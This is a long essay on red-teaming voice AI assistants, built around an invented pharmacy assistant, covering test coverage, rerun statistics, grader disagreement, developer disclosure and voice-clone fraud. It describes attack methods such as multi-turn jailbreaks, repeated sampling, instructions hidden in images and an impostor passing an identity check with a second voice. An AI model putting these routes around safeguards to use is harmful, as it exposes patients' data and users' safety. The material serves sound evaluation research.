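Random assignments, planned combinations and free exploration all use the same testers' time. If a call and its write-up take 20 minutes, 6,500 conversations take about 2,170 hours. A pairwise set of 255 conversations takes 85 hours, and a set covering every combination of three features takes at least 425. One conversation in every cell would take 10,200 hours. The basic planned tests therefore leave plenty of time for exploration, and competition for testers' time becomes serious only when a team wants higher-order combinations or many repeats.

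Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. They point to two earlier campaigns, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, where instructions were looser and conversations clustered around malicious requests and personal data. But the campaigns differed in more than their instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison what caused the clustering. The researchers also acknowledge that strict parameters may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

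Exploration can reveal a type of problem that nobody thought to put in the grid, as it did when GPT-4o copied its testers' voices. Planned tests are useful even when they find nothing, because they show where the system passed, whereas exploration that finds nothing leaves little to report. A sensible team would complete the pairwise set early, using software to play saved or synthetic recordings where these are good enough, and give most of the remaining human time to exploration. It can then compare how many new types of problem each kind of work finds per hour. If exploration stops finding any, the team can move those hours to three-way combinations or bring in different testers.

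### What a coverage statement should contain

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends documenting the uncertainties that remain after testing, because red teaming can't guarantee complete coverage. A developer can do this in a page. The statement below is an invented example for the pharmacy's assistant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 3.2 with the chain's instructions. Filters off in round one, on in rounds two and three |
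| People | 38 testers, 11 of whom speak Spanish |
| Calls | 1,900 in English and 500 in Spanish, with a count for each area. The smallest is self-harm in Spanish, with 22 |
| Combinations | Every pair of area, language, type of caller and line condition. Every combination of three for wrong doses only |
| Estimate | In 300 randomly assigned calls, 12 contained a type of failure found in no other call. The chance that the next such call reveals a new type is about 4% |
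| Not tested: no suitable testers | Callers over 70, callers with speech disorders |
| Not tested: legal reasons | Sexual content involving children |
| Not tested: no access | The model before its developer's safety training |
| Not tested: no time | Calls longer than ten minutes, relatives interpreting for a patient |

Each reason in the last four rows calls for a different response. The chain can recruit older callers and schedule longer calls, but it has to ask the model's developer about the untrained version.

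The pharmacy may also have to rely on some of the developer's statements without being able to check them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 safety claims in selected parts of the system cards for Claude and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders couldn't repeat. If the pharmacy relies on claims like these, it should list them separately from the results of its own calls.

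## Checking whether findings can be reproduced

Outsiders who test a developer's claim by sending prompts may get a different result, and so may the developer on another day. Reproducing the finding from the pharmacy's call from the kitchen with the fan could mean several things. An engineer can play the same recording to the same snapshot of the assistant to learn how often it confirms 15 ml. She can change the voice, wording or room to learn which callers are at risk. The chain can also ask an outside team to repeat the study with its own callers and grader, to learn whether the conclusion depends on who did the work.

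A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. If one recording triggers the wrong dose every time and no other recording does, the engineer has a reliable test for her fix, but the chief pharmacist has learned little about other callers.

### Why the same recording can get a different reply

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely option. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful typed requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

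Even at temperature zero, results changed between runs in 5% to 12% of cases. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic and to the judge, which alone caused at least 9 of one model's 81 changes. Results were least stable for requests for copyrighted material and most stable for requests about self-harm, perhaps because the limits on copyright are vaguer.

A developer may also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. For that reason, OpenAI warns in the GPT-Live card that its scores for older voice models may differ from those it published at launch. A tester who records only the product's name may later rerun the call on a different model.

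Safeguards differ between a consumer app, an API and an internal test tool, and some respond to what the tester does. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI's monitors can end a GPT-Live call or degrade the service after repeated abuse. Someone who plays the same forbidden request 50 times from one account could therefore be measuring the monitors' response instead of the model's.

Phone networks and calling apps compress sound, which discards part of it. A traditional phone line drops most sound above about 3,400 hertz, including much of what separates an "s" from an "f", and an app may compress more heavily when the connection weakens. If an engineer bypasses this compression by sending the tester's original file straight to the model, the failure may not recur, even though nothing has been fixed.

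Timing is harder to repeat because a recording doesn't adjust to the assistant's speech. On the fan call, the mother starts speaking 0.3 seconds before the assistant finishes its question. If the assistant words the question differently on the rerun, her recorded answer comes in too early or too late. The engineer can restore the saved conversation and replay only the last turn, but this repeats the words without the overlap. To test the overlap, the engineer needs software that follows the assistant's speech and starts the recording at the right moment.

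Finally, the grader may score the same reply differently the second time or apply a different standard. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automatic graders score the same 1,040 replies, 520 from each of two older Llama models. The replies were to harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix meant to prevent refusals. The graders agreed on 928 replies, but successful attacks were so rare that disagreement over the other 112 moved the success rate between 1.9% and 7.7%.

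Two graders disagreed about which model was weaker. One missed many fake-news replies, while the other flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. One researcher's labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate also depended on the cutoff. With a grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

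An engineer should regrade the saved replies before rerunning the assistant, especially if the grader scores audio, where pitch or pauses may affect the result.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the engineer plays a recording ten times and the assistant fails three times. Her best estimate of the failure rate is 30%, but ten reruns leave a lot of room for error. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of reruns and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

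[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384,

or about 11% to 60%. If the assistant fails once in ten reruns after a repair, the range is 2% to 40%, so the engineer can't yet tell whether the repair helped.

The pharmacist who made the fan call recorded four wrong doses in ten calls with the fan on and none in ten with it off. Chance could explain this result. If the fan made no difference, four wrong doses scattered at random among 20 calls would all land in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. If twice as many calls gave the same error rates, eight in 20 with the fan on and none in 20 with it off, that probability would fall to 0.3%.

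Rare failures take many reruns to reproduce. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in ten reruns (0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82). An engineer would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once.

If she hears no failures in *n* reruns, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, as in the earlier calculation for 50 unsuccessful attempts to clone a voice.

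A hundred clean reruns are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. (The shortcut is too high for small numbers. For ten reruns it gives 30%, and the exact limit is 26%.)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to work out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. A clean test of a given size provides less evidence when the harm is rarer. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails once in 200 prompts as from one that fails once in 100, but only 1.3 times as likely if the two rates are once in 2,000 and once in 1,000.

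Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. These numbers come from checking how often a few replies give the same verdict as the full set. They are reasonable for learning how a model usually responds, but ten replies would miss most failures that occur once in 50 replies.

### Why one tester's calls are not independent trials

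These formulas assume that one result doesn't make another more likely. Successive turns in a conversation break that assumption, because the assistant responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the tester. An assistant that refuses at the start may go on refusing for the rest of the call, so 40 refusals may be little more evidence than one. The tester also chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Even separate calls by the same tester share a voice, a microphone and a set of favourite tricks.

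Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If each tester makes *m* calls, and ρ measures how alike one tester's results are (0 for no more than anyone else's, 1 for identical), then *n* calls are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose 20 testers make 50 calls each and hear no failures. If the 1,000 calls were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.3%. If results from the same tester have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the calls are equivalent to only about 169 independent trials, and the limit rises to roughly 1.8%. With 100 testers making ten calls each, the same number of calls would be equivalent to about 526 independent trials. The team can't estimate ρ from a campaign without failures, so it has to use a value from similar tests or report the limit for several values.

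Playing one recording to a fixed snapshot in fresh conversations comes much closer to independence, but the resulting rate applies only to that recording.

### Changing the voice, the wording or the room

The pharmacy could find out how widely the wrong dose occurs by recording five people asking about the syrup in three wordings and two rooms, then playing each of the 30 recordings ten times. If every speaker gets the wrong dose in the kitchen, the kitchen noise is the likely cause. If only one speaker does, the team should check whether her voice is the cause.

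Published tests give little help in choosing which voices to try. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests in six emotional tones, keeping the words and the speaker the same. They set the models to choose the most likely words, which removes most of the randomness. The open model SALMONN 7B gave unsafe replies to 22% of the requests in a fearful voice and 34% in a neutral one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate ranged only from 2.8% in an angry voice to 4.8% in a disgusted one.

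The worst tone varied by model, so a team can't test only one "difficult" voice. Feng and colleagues also conclude that most models were least safe when the emotion was of medium strength, but their figures show this for only five of the ten.

A change of voice can also affect how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, found that Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them when they were spoken in male voices and 41.8% in female voices. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often.

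Whether a model replies in text or speech can also affect whether a finding is reproduced. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested models as assistants for smart glasses, using video and spoken requests. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gave unsafe answers 66.2% of the time when it replied in text and 72.9% when it replied in speech, although the rate barely changed for most of the other models they tested both ways. An engineer who tries to reproduce a spoken failure through a text interface may therefore miss it.

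Equal failure rates can hide changes in individual findings. Suppose a team plays 100 requests in two voices and the system fails on ten in each. If only four requests fail in both voices, six of the original ten findings disappeared when the voice changed, and six others appeared. The team has to compare the results request by request to see this. McNemar's test, which Wan and colleagues used to compare attacks, counts only the requests whose result changed. Here six changed in each direction, so neither voice looks riskier overall. The team should also replay the requests in the first voice, because if six findings disappear there too, randomness explains the change just as well as the voice does.

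### When two attack success rates can be compared

An outside team that repeats a study will usually get a different attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such a rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and the conditions they work under. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each study estimated its own accurately.

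In a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, the new method scored 89% and the older one 31%. The researchers had generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one reply with the older method. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending each of 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. It is reasonable to test whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through, but a comparison has to give both sides the same number of tries.

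The requests themselves can also be flawed. One of those 160 supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests under "political activities" clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

Using the same grader for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In another of their examples, two systems each give unsafe replies half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet it flags 46% of one system's replies and 60% of the other's. This would happen if it caught 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe replies, but caught 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flagged 30% of its safe replies. The researchers recommend checking the grader separately on each system.

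Suppose the pharmacy reports that its assistant fails 4% of the time and a rival chain reports 20%. The table shows how these figures could come from equally safe assistants.

| What has to match | Pharmacy | Rival | Effect on the rival's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Confirms a wrong dose | Confirms a wrong dose or omits a warning | More replies count as failures |
| Attempt budget | One reply per question | Ten replies per question | More chances to fail |
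| Input distribution | Questions from ordinary callers | Questions that an earlier model got wrong | Harder questions |
| Grader | Pharmacist with the script | Text model with an automatic transcript | Unknown errors in both directions |
| Aggregation | Share of replies that fail | Share of questions with at least one failure | One bad reply in ten makes the whole question a failure |

Very large differences between results may hold even when the testing methods don't fully match. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders ranked the suffix attack far below one that alters the model's internal workings to stop it refusing. But the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader, so a reader could trust the order but not the size of the gap. When results are closer, one team should test both systems on the same recordings. A tester who only wants to show that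 a failure is possible doesn't need a rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

### What developers disclose

Readers can check these conditions only if the developer publishes them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's early Claude models. Only three made specific examples of harmful behaviour public, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost, which would help outsiders judge whether they could afford a similar study. The researchers wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection.

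Researchers have since measured the effects of some of the missing details and shown that the instructions, the grader and the number of attempts each change the result. This evidence is a much stronger argument for publishing those details than a general appeal for openness.

Practice has improved less consistently, and OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-Live than about GPT-4o. In their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that some reports included the full prompts, while others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts this with computer security, where red teams are expected to demonstrate a weakness and work with the system's owner to fix it.

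Outside reviewers may not solve the problem if the public learns little about their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure about an outside review: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary and a detailed report. The statement alone provides little accountability, and readers may take it as evidence that the developer's safeguards are adequate.

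### Whether to release prompts and recordings

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a little-known way around the safeguards can help people misuse the model before anyone fixes the flaw. Publishing recordings also exposes testers to voice cloning, and a clip of a tester asking for bomb-making instructions could damage their reputation even with the name removed, because friends and colleagues can recognise the voice.

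Without the inputs testers used, outsiders can't tell whether a "harmful" request was really harmful, whether the grader was right or whether a later model still fails. Attackers can also find many failures on their own, so withholding the inputs may hinder honest researchers more than criminals. The case for releasing inputs is strongest when the developer has fixed the failure and the inputs don't work on other models, and weakest when they contain detailed instructions for serious violence, which stay dangerous after any fix.

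Using synthetic speech avoids exposing a tester. Feng and colleagues released their emotional recordings, which were all made with a synthetic voice. A team that replaces a real voice with a synthetic one has to check that the failure still occurs, because the original voice may have caused it. Changing a voice's pitch to disguise it can also remove the failure.

For their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues kept the raw attacks private but offered them on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. They also suggest that anyone who can't publish the exact instructions should describe features such as their length, examples and definitions of harm.

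A developer could go further by arranging a private replication. An outside team would work on the developer's premises with the original recordings and the same snapshot, rerun findings it chose at random, and add some new voices. It would then publish how many findings it reproduced, but not the inputs. The agreement should let the team publish an unfavourable result, because otherwise readers would hear only of successful replications. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so a later team can confirm it has the same set.

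### A minimum reporting list

The table below lists what a reader needs to interpret a voice red-teaming result or repeat the study. The last column applies these items to OpenAI's GPT-Live card, which covers both red teaming and the two sets of benchmark prompts.

| What to report | What OpenAI discloses for GPT-Live |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot and test dates | Names the models and describes the stages of training; no snapshot identifiers or test dates |
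| Safeguards and other models involved | No system-level safeguards during red teaming; benchmarks ran with delegation to other models, which it doesn't name |
| Testers, languages and instructions | Internal and external testers "across languages"; no numbers, list of languages or instructions |
| Risks tested and left untested | Names the main risks tested; no list of gaps |
| Number of attempts, and how many came from each tester or conversation | Three rounds of red teaming; no counts of attempts or benchmark prompts |
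| Source of the inputs and audio conditions | Real users' recordings and synthetic speech, chosen to be difficult; no details of compression or noise |
| Grader, success rule, cutoff and known errors | Scores replies for safety; no description of the grader or its accuracy |
| Reruns and aggregation | Average scores by category; no rerun rates or number of replies per prompt |
| Uncertainty | States that two declines are not statistically significant; no intervals |
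| Findings before and after repair | Names the areas it prioritised and reports that the repairs held; no counts |
| Examples, and reasons for withholding the rest | No prompts, recordings or reasons |

In its card, OpenAI discloses some things that developers often leave out, such as the missing safeguards and the fact that the scores don't represent ordinary use. But the card doesn't give enough detail for an outside team to repeat either the red teaming or the benchmarks. OpenAI may well have those details in its own records, and their absence from the card doesn't show that it skipped reruns or used a poor grader.

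OpenAI could fill most of the gaps without revealing any attack prompts or exposing anyone's voice. It could publish the number of attempts, the languages, the grader's error rates and the confidence intervals. A pharmacy chain that wants to build on GPT-Live-1 could ask for the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and replay its own recordings each time OpenAI changes the model.

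## Judging whether testers resemble real attackers and users

The pharmacy could reproduce every finding from its campaign and still miss how a real attacker would approach the assistant. Its testers know they are testing, and the chain pays them by the hour. A former partner trying to find out which medicines a patient takes is motivated by a grudge and has a phone and plenty of time. A realistic test reproduces the features of his situation that affect whether he succeeds.

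### What makes a test realistic

The table compares two invented callers with a test that an engineer could run cheaply.

| Feature | Former partner | Tired parent | Quick automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One patient's list of medicines | The right dose | Any broken rule |
| Skill | No technical training, but knows the patient well | None needed | Expert in getting past safeguards |
| Access | Phone line | Phone line | The model's API |
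| Attempts | Several calls over a week | One call | Hundreds |
| Voice | His own, an imitation or a clone | Natural and tired | Synthetic |
| Route of the sound | Live microphone | Live microphone next to a fan | Digital file |
| Safeguards | On | On | Off |

When testers feed a digital file directly into a system, the sound does not pass through a loudspeaker, a room or a phone network, and a subtle alteration may not survive all three. If the product also lets users upload recordings, an attacker can bypass the microphone too, so a file is the realistic test.

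The automated test resembles neither caller, but it is still worth running because it might show within a day that the model will read out a patient's medicines, early enough for the chain to strengthen the identity check. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* accepts speculative attacks as a way to discover new techniques. For other exercises, it recommends frequently updated profiles of likely attackers, based on intelligence about real threats and the system's own records.

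Even a perfectly realistic test can't show how often harm will occur, because that also depends on how many people make each kind of call. Suppose the assistant discloses a patient's medicines to 40% of impostors and confirms a wrong dose in 0.2% of dose questions. In a month with 20 impostors and 30,000 dose questions, it would disclose eight patients' medicines and confirm 60 wrong doses, so the failure with the much lower rate would affect more people. Testing can estimate the two rates, but the chain has to get the numbers of callers from its call records and complaints, where successful impostors may not appear.

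### Simple misuse

Attackers have little reason to use a complicated method when a simple one works. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's AI red team report that basic attacks often work as well as methods that calculate a damaging input mathematically, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture. They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 phishing pages that got past an automatic detector, in which attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Microsoft's team bases its comparison of simple and complicated attacks on experience and gives no success rates for either.

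NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested simple misuse of three voice assistants. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) took 20 false claims from NewsGuard's proprietary database, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. They put each claim to ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malign request for a script presenting it as fact. The table shows how many times each assistant repeated the false claim. The counts are calculated from the percentages in NewsGuard's chart, which The Decoder describes in *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*.

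| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malign | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 60 |

NewsGuard's opening paragraph swaps the malign figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, but only the chart's version adds up to the published totals.

The malign results for ChatGPT and Gemini differ by one reply. With 20 prompts each, the 95% range is about 30% to 70% for ChatGPT and 26% to 66% for Gemini, so the test can't show which is worse. Alexa+ clearly did better than both, since chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between its zero and Gemini's nine.

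The reason Alexa+ did better is less clear. Amazon mentioned its partnerships with news organisations and its safeguards. NewsGuard credits access to accurate news in its subheading, but acknowledges that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences. NewsGuard also tested no true claims, so an assistant that rejected every claim would have scored as well as Alexa+.

The test is realistic in several ways. NewsGuard used products anyone can use, with their safeguards on, and a propagandist might well ask for a radio-style script. Some of the malign prompts included instructions meant to get around the safeguards. But a propagandist could also write the script and have a text-to-speech service read it aloud, so the assistants' failures may add little to what he can already do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that critics have accused jailbreak research of ignoring such alternatives.

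The overall rates of 22% and 23% weight the three kinds of prompt equally. If 95% of people asking ChatGPT about these claims used neutral questions, 4% leading ones and 1% malign ones, it would repeat the falsehood about 6% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real proportions, and one failure in 20 neutral questions gives only a very rough estimate of how often the assistant repeats falsehoods to ordinary users.

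### Persistent attackers

NewsGuard tried each prompt once on each assistant, but a person who is refused can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64% (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>).

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, though. The 2% might be an average in which a tenth of requests work one time in five and the rest never work. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 50 times would then have only about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal could do much better, and one who learns from the refusals could exceed the 64% expected from independent attempts.

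Safeguards around the model also limit how many times an attacker can try. If the pharmacy blocks a caller after five suspicious attempts, the 64% falls to about 10%, unless he can ring from another number. Fifty three-minute calls take two and a half hours, which might deter a prankster but not someone hoping to empty a bank account. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth.

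Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, most of which have since been superseded. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. The success rate rose from 3% with single prompts to 25% with multi-turn attacks for GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro.

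The rates for all three Amazon models fell instead, with Nova Lite's dropping from 64% to 29%. Persistence alone can't explain a fall, because an attacker with several turns could start with the single prompt and lose nothing by continuing. The difference must also reflect the choice of attacks or how Cisco counted them. Cisco counted successes per attack, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, so a conversation in which one of five attacks worked would apparently count as a 20% success rate, even though the attacker got what he wanted.

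The study is good evidence that single-prompt scores are a poor guide to longer conversations, since the models' ranking changed so much. It is weaker evidence of how much persistence helps, and it reports no results for speech. Conley and Chang tested the models without the safeguards of finished products, and they say their rates don't estimate how common attacks are in the real world.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It argues on its blog that if no model withstands repeated attacks, protection has to come from outside the model, and it says the findings are meant to inform its own security product, AI Defense. The figures may still be right, but a buyer should want confirmation from someone who doesn't sell that kind of protection.

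### Getting natural speech into a test

Software can make thousands of attempts, but usually in a synthetic voice. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) combined an automated search with real speech. One language model planned a conversation that might make a voice model fail, and another wrote the user's lines, which text-to-speech software read aloud. If the voice model did not fail, the planner made the next turn harder. Once the voice model failed, the planner summarised the tactic that worked in a short outline for a person to follow.

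The researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, then asked people to record their own conversations. Contributors could use an outline but had to put it in their own words, and they could change the subject. They hesitated, rambled and corrected themselves, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." The researchers collected 452 conversations in English from 47 speakers, with about 15 hours of their speech.

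To see whether natural speech mattered, Gosai and colleagues transcribed 385 of the conversations automatically and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts. On average, models that replied in text passed 7.5% more often, in relative terms, with the synthetic voice than with the human speakers. GPT Realtime's pass rate rose from 24% to 29%. But models that replied in speech did 2.5% worse with the synthetic voice, so a synthetic test isn't always easier. The comparison left out conversations with interruptions or important background sounds, where real recordings probably matter most.

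*Audio MultiChallenge* tests capability rather than safety, so a model that fails might forget details without being dangerous. The test measures whether a model remembers details, follows instructions, stays consistent and keeps track of corrections, and the researchers graded only the text of its replies. The best model in the paper, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, passed 55% of the conversations.

The method would suit safety testing too. The pharmacy's engineers could search automatically for dose questions that confuse the assistant, such as one where the caller changes the number halfway through. Parents could then ask those questions in their own words from their kitchens. They should call the real phone number, because Scale's contributors recorded one turn at a time at a higher sound quality than a phone line carries. Some failures will disappear when people ask the questions instead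 of software. The team should fix the remaining failures first, but keep the original recordings as a check on the model.

### Documented voice fraud

Testers' methods can also be compared with those used in real crimes. In September 2026, Greek police arrested two men in Nea Ionia, near Athens. According to the police account in Newsit's *Νέα Ιωνία*, gang members rang people about a supposed fibre-optic installation. If a victim had doubts, the caller suggested checking with a relative and asked for the relative's number. The gang then recorded the relative's voice in a short call, cloned it and rang the victim back, using the cloned voice to confirm the story. Police have linked the gang to five other cases and estimate its gains at more than 1 million euros.

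Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that a 69-year-old man in India handed over 5 million rupees after a WhatsApp call from someone who sounded like a revered figure in his community. Police were still examining the recordings for signs of AI. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reports that Mexican police arrested a former state treasurer, members of his family and a bodyguard on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency. Both accounts describe allegations, and neither names the software.

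| Case | What a campaign would probably have anticipated | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A fraudster clones a private person's voice | The clone only answers the victim's doubts, after human callers have told the story |
| India | Someone imitates a famous person to ask for money | The person may be famous only within one community, and so absent from a list of celebrities |
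| Mexico | Someone clones a politician's voice | The purpose is private extortion, which a rule about election misinformation wouldn't cover |

Microsoft's red team had anticipated part of this. It got a language model to act as a scammer and connected it to speech recognition and a realistic synthetic voice. The resulting system could hold the whole conversation by itself. This showed that automated phone fraud was possible, but not how many people would fall for it. The Greek gang instead had people do the talking and, according to the police, used AI to supply a voice that the victim trusted.

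The pharmacy's testers imitated patients from the start of a call. The Greek case suggests a new test, in which the caller admits that he isn't the patient. When the assistant refuses to help, he offers to put her on the line, and a second voice confirms her name and date of birth. If the chain's rule requires only that "the patient" agree, the assistant may disclose her medicines without breaking the rule. The chain could require a call back to the number in the patient's record.

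Crime statistics are too broad to show how common voice fraud is. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says the FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in America in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but cloned voices are only one of the methods included. About $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which adds that the FBI thinks the true AI-related figures may be higher. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Their losses are a good reason for the pharmacy to recruit testers over 70, whom its campaign lacked.

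### Testing models or whole systems

A bank or a pharmacy can make these frauds harder by calling back on a known number, but testers would not find this defence by testing a voice model. Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that the field focuses too much on models. They would apply red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement.

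In the first stage, the pharmacy chain has to decide whether the assistant should discuss children's doses at all or pass those calls to a pharmacist. During maintenance, someone has to check that a revised leaflet reaches the assistant. At retirement, the chain will hold thousands of recordings that a thief could use to clone patients' voices. Even a flawless test of the model could leave all of these problems unaddressed.

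Developers also have good reason to test the model separately, because it may go into many products they never see, and fixing a fault in it can help all of them. Amy Chang, who worked on Cisco's study, argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that safeguards around the model reduce risk without removing it, so the underlying model limits how safe any product can be. Her argument is persuasive for a harm such as instructions for making a weapon, where one reply that gets past the filters may be enough to cause harm, but less so for a disclosed prescription, which a good identity check can prevent regardless of the model.

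Microsoft's account, which Majumdar and colleagues cite, is the nearest thing to a developer's reply, though it came out before their paper and agrees with much of it. In it, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from the harm that could occur and work backwards to the ways of causing it. Many of their exercises attack complete systems. In one application that processed video, the fault they found was in an outdated software component rather than the AI model, and it could let a malicious file reach the service's internal resources.

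Microsoft's experience shows that the criticism applies more to some developers than others, though Microsoft's red team still mostly examines the technology rather than the company and its incentives. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their broader approach would require companies to change how they work and would need tools that don't yet exist, and that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI. They also offer no measurements showing that broader exercises prevent more harm.

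It makes sense for the model's developer to test what the model will say and do, and for the pharmacy, which has the authority to drop a feature, to test its identity check, leaflets, staff and phone line. But a problem can go unnoticed if each company assumes the other has tested for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in more complex ones, so someone also has to test the finished assistant with everything connected.

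### Harm without an attacker

Most callers to the pharmacy just want an answer. Microsoft's red team imitates such ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone works to get it, yet most research assumes an attacker.

Testers looking for accidental harm need to make ordinary requests and repeat them often enough to show a pattern. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating their sex. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the images by hand. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary could be chance, but the same result in all 50 would be hard to dismiss.

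The team also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or talks about self-harm. It is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible effects on the user. Such guidelines are more useful than a list of forbidden words because a polite, accurate reply can still leave a desperate person worse off.

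Emotional reliance is harder to test because it can develop even when every reply is correct. A widower might ring the pharmacy's assistant every evening to ask about his tablets and get a correct, kind answer each time, yet stop ringing his daughter within two months. A grader who listened to any one of the calls would pass it. A tester playing a lonely man for an hour can check whether the assistant discourages him from seeing his family, but can't reproduce a habit formed over two months.

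Majumdar and colleagues call such long-term changes in behaviour second-order effects, and want evaluations to follow people over time. A developer could recruit volunteers, assign them at random to different versions of the assistant, and ask them every week about loneliness, sleep and contact with friends. Random assignment matters because people who are already lonely may use a companionable assistant more, so heavy use alone doesn't show that the assistant caused the loneliness. The study would also need a rule for when researchers must step in if a volunteer gets worse.

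The pharmacy is too small to run such a study, but it can look for callers who ring far more often than their prescriptions require. With their consent, a pharmacist could phone them and ask how they are.
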